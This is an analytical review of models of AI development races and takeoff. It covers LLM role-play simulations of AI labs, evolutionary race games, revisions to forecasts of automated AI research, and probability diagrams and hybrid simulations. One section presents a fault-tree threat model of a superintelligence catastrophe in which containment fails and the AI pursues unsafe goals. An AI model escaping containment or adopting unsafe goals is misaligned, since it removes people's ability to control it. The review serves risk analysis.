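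An open-source simulation from May 2026 uses a richer game in which language models play their own developers. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. Each turn represents a year. The models can exchange short messages, and each then chooses up to two actions without seeing the others' choices. Possible actions include buying computing power, lobbying their government and trying to reduce a rival's influence. Panels of three language models check the moves and score the results. In a few dozen early three-turn runs, a simulated breakthrough in alignment research encouraged openness, while partial nationalization encouraged the players to accumulate resources. Cooperation tended to rise with communication, though the rules required players to be truthful about their actions.

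Such a simulation probably reflects what has been written about companies more than how companies behave. The models have learned from the writing of companies, journalists and critics, so a model that plays Anthropic cautiously may only be reproducing Anthropic's reputation. It also doesn't have to satisfy investors or meet a payroll. A model isn't a good stand-in for a company just because that company made it. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano both come from OpenAI, yet one played Unsafe three times as often as the other. The scoring also affects behavior, since players in the May simulation changed their strategies when its designers gave more weight to resources or to good behavior.

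Having every model play every company would separate some of these explanations. The results would reflect Claude's own tendencies if it behaved the same way when playing OpenAI and Anthropic, or a shared picture of Anthropic if all four models played that company alike. Researchers would have to compare the simulated choices with real decisions the companies made after the models' training ended to learn whether that picture is accurate. Until someone does this, role-play is better suited to finding loopholes in a proposed rule than to predicting whether companies will obey it.

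### Copying, small numbers and free parameters

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, object that the evolutionary approach assumes natural selection can weed out unsafe developers and doesn't model developers' strategic choices. In their own model, a rival refuses the race leader's offer to pay it to stop competing, because it foresees that the leader will have no reason to keep paying once the rival has fallen far enough behind. Sharing technology can work better, because it keeps the rival close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement. Developers that only copy past success can't anticipate a broken agreement, so they would accept the payments until the leader stopped making them.

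The result about permanently safe hubs has the same weakness. Neighbors copy the safe hub because its payoff is high, but a strategic rival would notice that a company committed to safety is easier to beat, since at 60% risk unsafe play against it earns 61 instead of 51. Copying also depends on developers surviving. They can learn from a rival's failed product, but not from a catastrophe that destroys everyone.

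Defenders can reply that real decision-makers don't calculate perfectly either. In the laboratory game at 90% risk, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and reciprocate, so neither would ever choose Unsafe. People chose it more than half the time. That is evidence against perfect calculation, but not for the copying model, which made nearly the same prediction under strong selection. Copying is most plausible for practices that companies repeat often and whose results they can soon observe, such as how long to test a product, and it poorly describes a single decision about whether to honor a treaty.

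The second difficulty is that there are too few leading AI companies to treat as a population. Suppose one developer accidentally adopts a strategy with a slightly lower payoff than everyone else's, so that selection strength times the payoff difference is 0.1. Among 100 developers, the strategy eventually spreads to all the others in about one case in 200,000. Among five, it does so in 16% of cases. A result about which strategy a large population favors is therefore weak evidence about five companies. Even the smallest population in the epidemic study had 50 people.

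Modelers can partly answer this by setting the population to five and reporting how often each outcome occurs rather than the average outcome. They can also count start-ups, university groups and teams within companies as developers, though few of these could win a race to build the most advanced AI. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that most existing models assume the winner takes everything, although several developers might coexist. If the loser in the near-prize race instead received a quarter of the prize, safe play would spread at risks above about 53% rather than 78%.

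Evolutionary models have enough free parameters to fit almost any pattern. Fernández Domingos and Han matched their data best with a selection strength of 0.01, compared with 2 in the version that predicted 99%, 98% and 2%. At 0.01, a player who compares themselves with someone who earned 50 points more has only a 62% probability of copying that person. As selection strength approaches zero, the model predicts 50% Unsafe play at every level of risk, because its four strategies form two symmetric pairs: always safe and always unsafe, and two reciprocal strategies that differ only in their first move. The observed 56% to 64% is not far from 50%, so the model fits largely because payoffs hardly matter in it. Fernández Domingos and Han also chose the strategies after seeing how people played, and three observed frequencies are too few to test such a flexible model.

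Some results are less flexible. The 33% and 78% thresholds in the original race model don't depend on selection strength, and the strong-selection prediction of 2% was specific enough to be proven wrong. A fair test of the fitted version would keep its strategies and parameters fixed and check whether it predicts how people play under a new rule, such as one that makes the loser share the harm from the winner's setback.

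## How dated predictions from these models have fared

Takeoff models are easier to test than race games or simulations of copying because many of them predict dates. None of the main milestones had arrived by early December 2026, so no predicted date can be confirmed yet. But several predictions have already shifted by years, and it is usually possible to tell whether the change came from new data or new equations.

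### New data and new equations

With Davidson's 2023 settings, the Full Takeoff Model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than those settings assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, the same equations with newer data give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The error was therefore in the inputs, and it is little evidence for or against the self-improvement loop, which had barely begun to operate. GATE, which contains a similar loop, gives 2034 with its median inputs.

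The forecast behind AI 2027 has moved later. Its timelines model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, while the AI Futures Model of December 2025 predicted one in 2032. The forecasters say their date for full coding automation moved later by roughly three to five years. They attribute most of this shift to better modeling of how AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, and less to new evidence.

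They have since revised their dates three times. The table includes one newer milestone, the automated coder, which is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

| Date | Model or forecaster | Milestone | Median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Full Takeoff Model | AGI | 2040 | Original forecast |
| By December 2025 | Full Takeoff Model, newer data | AGI | Late 2020s or early 2030s | Faster progress in computing power and algorithms |
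| April 2025 | AI 2027 timelines model | Superhuman coder | 2027 to 2028 | Original forecast |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Model | Superhuman coder | 2032 | New equations for AI's help with research |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mostly follows the new model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Evidence since December |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | New measures of coding speed and revenue; dates only slightly earlier |
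| November 2026 | All the forecasters | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The April revision, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved Lifland's date by about as much as Kokotajlo's. The November revision again put the superhuman researcher in the same year as the original takeoff forecast. So the December 2025 model, despite its better equations, moved the dates away from those its developers now expect. This doesn't vindicate the older model, because a model can give a good date when its errors cancel out.

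### Three methods that agreed

By August the AI Futures Project had lost some confidence in time horizons, partly because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It added two other estimates of how much effective compute the milestone requires, one extrapolated from the leading AI company's revenue and the other from how much AI speeds up coding.

A simplified version of the coding method can be worked out by hand. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI currently sped up coding by a factor of 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to a factor of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Anthropic employees had reported a factor of 4 in the spring, and the survey data suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which together would shorten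 the wait to nine months. Kokotajlo chose more cautious values because employees probably overestimate their own gains and because other researchers expected slower growth.

A reader of the update rightly objected that a speed-up, however large, doesn't show that AI can work without people. If AI did 95% of coding tasks instantly and people did the rest, coding would be 20 times as fast, but the company would still need its engineers.

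All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement was weak evidence because the same person had guessed the inputs for each method and all three shared the rest of the model. Less than three months later, Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman researcher moved at least a year earlier.

### A result the model had nearly ruled out

The reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

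Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 1.74). Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. If a rival model had seemed equally plausible in August and had given it a 20% chance, the rival would now be at least five times as plausible as theirs.

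However, the observation is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analyzes the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. At 1.4, AI's contribution would be about 1.3, which would be much less surprising. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the attribution to AI.

Lifland and colleagues haven't determined whether the inputs or the equations were wrong. For now, they kept both unchanged and selected the simulations that matched METR's estimate. The median arrival date for the superhuman researcher in those runs is February 2027. The date is later if the runs must also show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in runs that meet both conditions than in most of those that match only the November estimate. Simpler extrapolations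 gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Selecting runs in this way works well if the true inputs were in an unlikely part of their ranges. But if the equations omit something important, the selected runs will have wrong inputs that happen to compensate for the omission, as happened with the fitted epidemic equations. So a date based on the few surviving runs is less trustworthy than the model's detail might suggest.

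In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that progress on the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. The median individual prediction was at 84%, but they considered that a worse indicator. The scenario predicted automated coding 1.75 years after April 2025. Dividing that period by the pace moves the date to late 2027 at 65%, or spring 2027 at 84%.

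In August the forecasters raised their estimate to between 70% and 90%. AI's effect on research speed was then among the measures furthest behind the scenario, partly because they had lowered their estimate of that effect for early 2025. By November, they put the effect five months ahead of the scenario. The average pace across many measures was a poor guide to AI's effect on research speed, which matters most for takeoff.

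### Extending the time-horizon trend

A much simpler forecast extrapolates METR's measured time horizons. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. At that rate, they would reach about seven hours by November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, almost four times the forecast, for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also estimated that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

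The original report mentioned signs of a faster pace in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 revision, points out that those signs rested on six data points. The commentary put the revised growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted that slower growth would return in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, made a more careful extrapolation in January 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 because the trend might be speeding up, with an 80th percentile of 40. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, up from 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. In March Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too low. But November's result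 of 27 hours is close to the forecast of 24, although the comparison is rough because the new tasks are harder. Early results near the limit of a test deserve little weight. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, for example, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

One weakness of the time-horizon trend as a forecasting tool is its uneven scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to show that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a steady trend line can hide changes in how fast AI is improving.

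The level of the trend line is also less certain than its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is about four months of progress at the current pace.

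The choice of tasks matters more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models' time horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's suite. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a difference of almost 16 months. Models lag on tasks that require judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

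Even so, the simple trend has been more useful than the larger models for predicting the next year. It has one main parameter, and new measurements quickly show when that parameter is wrong. Researchers build the larger models because the trend can't predict what happens once AI does most of the research.

### Scores for forecasters

The broadest scoring of AI forecasts covers people rather than these models. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with the expectations of several groups. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own predictions were also too low. Todd had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set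 of extremely hard math problems, but models reached 94% by September.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found smaller errors over a shorter period. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was 20 points, on a cybersecurity test. The two sets of scores don't conflict, because forecasters who were nearly right about 2025 could still have predicted far too little progress for 2026.

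None of this shows how well takeoff models perform, because people adjust or ignore the models' outputs. Lifland's original model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, and Lifland chose 2030 to allow for unknown errors. In August 2026 Lifland still thought the later date looked more accurate. If the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland now expects, the adjustment went in the wrong direction. Lifland's judgment and the model would then score differently, and readers can tell which was better only if forecasters publish both numbers.

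### What AI companies measure

Takeoff models need an estimate of how much research AI already does. OpenAI published figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Anthropic published its figures in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development and in its October securities filing. The table compares both companies' figures with estimates by Anthropic's staff and with METR's assessment.

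| Measure | Earlier | Latest | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks of two to four hours that OpenAI's agents complete unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) | Success on tasks given to agents |
| AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | Share of Anthropic's work, as rated by its own models |
| Anthropic's code contributions written by Claude | | Over 90% (September) | Quantity of code |
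| Speed-up reported by Anthropic staff | 4-fold, coding only (April) | 12-fold (autumn) | Employees' impressions |
| Anthropic's pace of progress | | 2-fold (October) | Results on well-defined tasks |

These figures can't all be used as estimates of the same input. In METR's simpler model, automating a fraction f of research tasks multiplies the labor on each remaining task by 1/(1 − f). If Claude's 26% were f, labor would be about 1.35 times as effective. A 12-fold speed-up would require f to be 92%. The model's range for January 2026 was 25% to 50%, so Anthropic's 26% figure falls within that range, while its 12-fold figure implies far more automation.

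Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from both software and computing power, so if AI speeds up only software, software has to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Software research needs experiments as well as labor, and if the two matter equally, labor has to become 4 to 9 times as effective. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about 10 times. This estimate, which Cotra considers very uncertain, is close to what Anthropic's staff have reported.

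The match depends on giving labor an exponent of 0.5. METR's simpler model uses values from about 0.1 to 0.35. At 0.35, making software research 2 to 3 times as fast takes 7 to 23 times as much labor, and at 0.1 it takes more than a thousand times as much. If METR's assessment of Anthropic is right, the low end of the range is almost certainly wrong, unless AI is improving research in ways the model leaves out, such as better choices of experiment. This is probably the most useful test of a takeoff model's inputs so far.

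OpenAI's figures also show why a single automation rate can mislead. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If every step is necessary, the slower steps limit the whole process. OpenAI's success rate also doesn't cover tasks that researchers keep for themselves.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measures that would be closer to what the models need, including how researchers divide their time, how many researchers a company employs, how it allocates computing power, and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of wages. They stress that no single measure is enough. For example, researchers' time records could show whether people had stopped doing the tasks that Claude is said to lead.

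### Tests for models without dates

Race games and agent-based models have almost no dated predictions to score, because a game's rounds and an evolutionary model's copying steps usually have no fixed length in months. Gan's game gives a length for takeoff, but its baseline of 18 months comes from someone else's scenario, so checking that figure wouldn't test the game.

These models predict how behavior changes with circumstances. In *Racing to the Precipice*, for instance, developers who know they are nearly level take fewer precautions than a developer with a clear lead. A researcher could check this by recording how long each company tests its AI models before release and how close its nearest rival is at the time. The researcher would have to publish the prediction, that testing is shorter when a rival is close, before looking at the data. If chance alone decided the direction of each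 difference, the prediction would be right in at least nine of ten independent comparisons only about 1% of the time. Because testing methods improve over time, the comparisons would need to be between releases from about the same period.

A modeler could test an agent-based model of copying by fitting it to the companies that adopted a safety practice early, then predicting which ones adopt it next. Copying models imply that practices spread from successful companies to their imitators, whereas a strategic model might predict that companies wait until a rule binds their rivals. The laboratory race was a similar test, and the copying model with strong selection failed it at 90% risk. No one appears to have published a comparable test on AI companies. Because there are only a handful of leading ones, a single test could rule out only the boldest predictions.

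### The part of takeoff nobody has observed

If a takeoff model correctly predicted when coding would be automated, that would be only limited evidence that it is right about the speed of takeoff. The date depends mostly on computing power, hiring and trends before automation, while the speed of takeoff depends on what happens afterwards.

Suppose two models both predict an automated coder in mid-2028, and it arrives then. After full automation, r is 1.2 in the first model and 0.8 in the second. With β at 0.25 and fixed computing power, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the last in the first model and about 4% more in the second. Even after ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, the doubling time would have fallen by only 29% or risen by only 41%. Epoch's estimate of software progress in language models is far too imprecise to detect such a difference.

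METR's assessment is the first substantial evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but it covers a period when people still directed the research and computing power was growing. A one-time boost from better coding tools could also double the pace for a year. Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but whether it will compound is the main point in dispute. Repeated assessments would help, especially at companies whose computing power had stopped growing.

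Even a missed date may soon be hard to interpret. Since August, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow AI down, a late milestone won't be evidence against the model unless the forecasters have said beforehand how much delay to expect. To do that, they would need figures like Gould and Bostock's estimate of the delay from a 60-day waiting period.

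## Ways to join the four kinds of model

Gould and Bostock estimated that delay by adding a rule about dated events to a model of continuous growth. Analysts join different kinds of model because many questions about AI races involve more than one kind. For example, a developer's growth affects its rival's choices, which in turn affect growth. Analysts can build several kinds into one simulation, pass one model's result to another, connect sub-models in a diagram of probabilities, or keep the models separate and compare their results.

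### Passing one model's result to another

The easiest way to join two models is to run one and use its result as an input to the other. Sytsma did this in RAND's model of a leading and a following bloc, which needed an upper limit on how fast a technology gap could widen by itself. There is no historical precedent for this, so Sytsma used an estimate from Eth and Davidson's 2025 Forethought paper on automating AI research.

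The estimate starts from the effective compute that AI software provides, which has recently doubled about every six months. That is a continuous growth rate of ln 2 / 0.5, or about 1.4 a year. Automating AI research would multiply this pace by a factor m of 3 to 6. If only the leader automates, its software grows faster than the follower's by (m − 1) × 1.4 a year. Sytsma takes m = 4 and multiplies the result by two fractions. One, s, is the share of software progress that improves a bloc's technology in general, and the other, θ, is the share of the advantage that survives copying by the follower. With θ = 0.25 and s = 0.5, this gives

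0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53 a year,

which Sytsma rounds to 0.5.

Both fractions are assumptions. Sytsma cites evidence that algorithms account for 40% to 60% of progress in frontier AI, but s is a different fraction, the share of software progress that matters for technology in general. No comparable evidence supports θ. The table changes one value at a time. Its last column gives the share of the model's input range that lies above zero, where the blocs always diverge. The range starts at −0.30.

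| Values | Upper limit | Share of range above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Sytsma's | 0.53, rounded to 0.5 | 62.5% |
| θ = 0.1 | 0.21 | 41% |
| θ = 0.5 | 1.05 | 78% |
| s = 0.4 | 0.42 | 58% |
| s = 0.6 | 0.63 | 68% |
| m = 3 | 0.35 | 54% |
| m = 6 | 0.88 | 74% |

A guess about copying can therefore move the share of draws that are certain to diverge from 41% to 78%.

A more serious problem is that the number's meaning changes between its derivation and its use in the model. Sytsma derives it as a constant difference between two growth rates, which adds 0.5 a year to the logarithm of the lead whatever its size. The model then uses it as a coefficient that multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the logarithm of the lead is 1, which is a lead of about 2.7-fold. Starting from a twofold lead, with no other forces at work, a constant difference of 0.5 produces a lead of about 300-fold after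 ten years, while a coefficient of 0.5 produces one of more than 10^44.

The difference also affects whether the blocs diverge. If the advantage were constant and the gap otherwise closed at 0.2 a year, the lead would level off at about twelvefold (0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and e^2.5 ≈ 12). The blocs would then diverge only through one of the model's other feedback loops. The borrowed number would have fitted in Sytsma's equations as the leader's temporary head start, which is already a constant of the right form.

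The transfer left out another condition, a ceiling on software progress. Davidson and Houlden, in their companion work for Forethought, let software improve by only 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. A leader that improved at four times the recent pace would reach that ceiling in about 2.5 to 7 years, but Sytsma's simulations run for 20. When passing results between models fails, it is typically because a number is copied without its units, its range or the period for which it holds. The transfer also works in only one direction. In RAND's model a richer leader buys more hardware, which should speed up its software research, but the borrowed figure stays fixed.

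### Linking sub-models in a probability diagram

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes the larger project to which *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* belongs. The project's diagram has separate modules for topics such as hardware progress, takeoff and loss of control, and arrows connect the questions inside them. Users can enter probabilities for the early questions, and the software can then estimate probabilities for the later ones by Monte Carlo simulation.

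An arrow in this diagram means that learning about one thing should change the probability of another, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, if human-level AI is coming soon, few breakthroughs probably remain, so an arrow can run from the date to the number of breakthroughs, even though it is the number of breakthroughs that influences the date. This makes the diagram good for mapping disagreements but less suitable for predicting what a policy would do.

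A fault tree is a stricter kind of diagram. It starts from a bad outcome and branches down to the events that could combine to cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, while an OR gate means that one is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, placed six conditions under AND gates:

- Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence.
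- Someone builds the AI system that starts the process.
- Containment fails.
- Humans fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI doesn't adopt safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

They also added decisions that could change these conditions, such as setting up review boards for risky research, but no probabilities.

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) then assigned probabilities to three of the conditions and treated the other three as certain. They based these probabilities on a published disagreement between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and weighted each position by how convincing they found it.

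| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Humans fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| The AI doesn't adopt safe goals by itself | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.905 |
| Catastrophe (the product) | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Baum and colleagues inferred these figures from the two thinkers' arguments, mainly as an illustration, and warn that many could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

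They also point out a connection that the tree doesn't show. Cutting an AI system off from the outside world makes containment more likely to succeed, but it may also prevent the system from learning what people value. If strict confinement lowers the first probability from 0.51 to 0.40 but raises the second from 0.55 to 0.70, the chance of catastrophe stays at 25%, although an analyst who looked only at the containment branch would report a clear improvement.

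The most useful idea in the original tree is a gate marked "AND/OR?", which Barrett and Baum use where nobody knows how events combine. One such gate covers four kinds of safety measure built into an AI system before takeoff. Any one of them might be enough, or all four might be necessary. If each fails half the time, independently of the others, the chance of overall failure is 6% if one is enough and 94% if all four are necessary. A simulation can draw the type of gate at random along with the probabilities. Its results then reflect uncertainty about at least one structural assumption, which an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation leaves out.

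Long chains of AND conditions tend to produce low probabilities because they multiply many uncertain factors, as *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) acknowledges of its own method. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%. That is correct if each 80% already assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People often forget this adjustment and get a result that is too low, because success at one step usually makes success at the next more likely.

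Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent. In their example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Modeling such dependencies takes a lot of work because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of parameters, from 10 pairs for five parameters to 45 for ten.

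### Why these diagrams have trouble with feedback

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a Bayesian network as a graph whose nodes are events or states and whose arcs are conditional dependencies. Each node's probability is calculated from the nodes that point to it, so standard Bayesian networks don't allow loops. If a developer's lead affected its safety spending and that spending affected its lead, neither could be calculated first. The MTAIR diagram doesn't allow loops either. It treats the race to build advanced AI as an early input and the spread of AI among projects as a later result, so a narrowing lead can't make the race more intense.

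Modelers can get around this by giving every variable a separate node for each date. The lead in January affects safety spending in January, which affects the lead in July, and so on. Jackson and colleagues warn that this adds many parameters and much uncertainty. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, and one with six causes needs 64. Reusing the same probabilities for every date saves effort, but it assumes that developers respond to a lost lead in the same way however powerful AI has become. The result is a simulation in small time steps, which is usually easier to write directly.

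### Running several kinds in one simulation

Hybrid simulation combines at least two of system dynamics, discrete-event simulation and agent-based modeling. The best evidence on how well it works comes from operational research, which applies mathematics to problems such as hospital queues and supply chains. In *Hybrid simulation modelling in operational research*, Brailsford, Eldabi and colleagues (2018) reviewed 139 papers published between 2000 and 2016. In *Hybrid Modelling and Simulation (M&S)*, Mustafee, Harper and Onggo (2020) distinguish hybrid simulation from hybrid modeling, which combines simulation with other kinds of method. Solving a game at every step of a simulation would be an example of hybrid modeling.

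Brailsford and colleagues sort the links between sub-models into four types. In 64 of the 109 papers that described an application, the sub-models exchanged information whenever events in the simulation required it. In 26, they ran in turn in a fixed pattern. Seven papers mainly used one method and added minor features from another. Four combined the methods so fully that there was no clear boundary between them.

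One of the reviewed models uses the simplest form of this procedure. A discrete-event model of a hospital emergency department counts the patients who have waited more than three hours. At the end of each simulated hour, the user types this number into a system dynamics model, which calculates how productive the doctors are. The user then enters that result into the discrete-event model for the next hour. Simulating one day takes 23 of these exchanges. Most modelers now use software that automates them.

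A small hybrid of an AI race needs only a calculator. Developer X starts with a software level of 1.2 and developer Y with 1.0. In each half-year, a developer's level A grows by

0.5 × (1 − safety share) × A^1.2,

which is the growth equation with k = 1 and g = 1.2, applied every half-year to the part of the budget that doesn't go to safety. The software levels are the stocks. Every half-year an event, the budget review, prompts each developer to choose its safety share. Whoever is behind spends 10%, and whoever is ahead spends 40%. (This rule exaggerates a tendency for which the laboratory race gave only weak evidence.) In the first half-year X gains 0.5 × 0.6 × 1.2^1.2 = 0.37 and Y gains 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45.

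| Year | X | Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 | X |
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 1.45 | X |
| 1 | 2.09 | 2.15 | Y |
| 1.5 | 3.18 | 2.91 | X |
| 2 | 4.38 | 4.52 | Y |
| 2.5 | 7.03 | 6.36 | X |
| 3 | 10.15 | 10.50 | Y |

From the end of the first year, the lead passes to another developer at every review. A growth equation for one developer can't show this because it includes no rival, and a one-shot game can't because each player chooses only once.

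Under this rule the leader always spends 40% on safety, but from year 1 onward, whoever is ahead at a review got there by spending only 10% in the half-year before. If the danger comes mainly from the most advanced system, the safety share that matters at those dates is 10%.

### Changing the rule

The next table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Change | X and Y after 3 years | The lead |
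|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 and 10.5 | Changes hands five times |
| Both always spend 25% on safety | 12.0 and 9.2 | X keeps it, and it grows from 20% to 30% |
| Each keeps its first choice | 7.6 and 14.1 | Y takes it in the first year and keeps it |
| Whoever is behind spends 30%, not 10% | 7.6 and 8.0 | Changes hands once, in the third year |
| The leader spends 10% and the other 40% | 18.7 and 6.0 | X keeps it, and it grows to threefold |
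| Each review uses levels from six months earlier | 11.7 and 9.1 | Changes hands twice and reaches 28% |
| Growth compounds within each half-year | 21.0 and 26.3 | Changes hands five times and reaches 26% |

When developers act on old information, the lead changes hands less often but grows larger, because a developer keeps racing after it has caught up. Secrecy between rivals could have this effect, though the example doesn't show how large the effect would be.

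The repeated changes of lead depend heavily on the half-year between reviews. If the developers reset their safety shares every month, Y would still catch up in the first year, but no later lead would exceed about 5% within the three years. With daily resets, that limit would be about 0.2%, so the two would be practically tied and would grow as if each spent 25% on safety. Y therefore catches up because of the spending rule, but the swings are large because the developers apply the rule so rarely. Brailsford and colleagues identify mismatched time steps as a likely reason modelers so seldom merge their sub-models completely.

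Y's ability to catch up also depends on the growth exponent, g. At g = 1.2, Y grows faster than X in percentage terms if 0.9 × Y^0.2 is greater than 0.6 × X^0.2, so X's lead must be less than 1.5^5, or about 7.6-fold. If the lead is larger, X pulls further ahead even though it spends four times as large a share on safety. For other exponents above 1, the limit is 1.5^(1/(g − 1)). It is about 3,300-fold at g = 1.05, Davidson and Houlden's median, and there is no limit at g = 1 or below. If growth is close to exponential, a rival that neglects safety can therefore catch up from very far behind, as long as the leader doesn't react. This conclusion requires both a growth equation and a rule for behavior, which a joined model can provide.

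A real leader would probably react. X could foresee that spending 40% would lose it the lead, and cut back earlier. Or, as in RAND's repeated game, both developers might hold back because they feared a worse race later. Adding such foresight would require payoffs for winning, losing and causing a disaster, which are harder to estimate than spending shares.

### Checking a hybrid

Verification checks that a program does what its designers intended, and validation checks that its results match the real world. In the review by Brailsford and colleagues, 30 of the 109 papers with an application reported verification, 24 reported statistical validation, and 11 reported asking experts whether the model looked right. Some teams tested each sub-model in the usual way but never tested the links between them. Of the 100 papers that discussed their data, 40 used only made-up or otherwise illustrative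 numbers. Three of all 139 papers described a model that somebody had put to real use, and only one of those had statistical validation.

These are models of hospitals, factories and supply chains, where data are much easier to get than in an AI race. A hybrid model of takeoff would probably do worse in every respect.

Modelers can still check the links. One team in the review placed an extra model between its two sub-models to compare the values they exchanged with expected values. Modelers can also try extreme inputs. In the two-developer example, a safety share of 100% should stop all growth, and equal shares should give the same levels as two separate growth equations. The example passes both checks, but they can't show whether real developers follow the spending rule.

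### Keeping the models separate

An analyst can instead put the same question to several models and see which answers hold in all of them. Brailsford and colleagues don't count this as hybrid simulation, because the models never exchange anything. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report an emerging consensus that AI risk needs several models rather than one unified model. An answer should inspire more confidence when models with different assumptions all produce it, and differences between their answers help to locate the assumptions that matter most. Two models may also favor the same policy even if they give different estimates of the size of the risk.

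The two earlier estimates of the delay from a 60-day waiting period, 360 days and 126 days, differ mostly because they assume different amounts of research would continue during the wait. This disagreement is useful because a regulator could ask companies how much research they would continue.

The race models allow a harder test. The table compares slowing down together with slowing down alone.

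| Model | Everyone slows down | One developer slows down alone |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's one-round game, c = 10 | Each gets 60 instead of 50 | It gets 34 instead of 50 |
| Han and colleagues, near prize, 60% risk | Each gets 51 instead of 31 | It gets 0.6 instead of 31 |
| Gan, three companies | Risk falls from 75% to 6% | Rivals may speed up or slow down |
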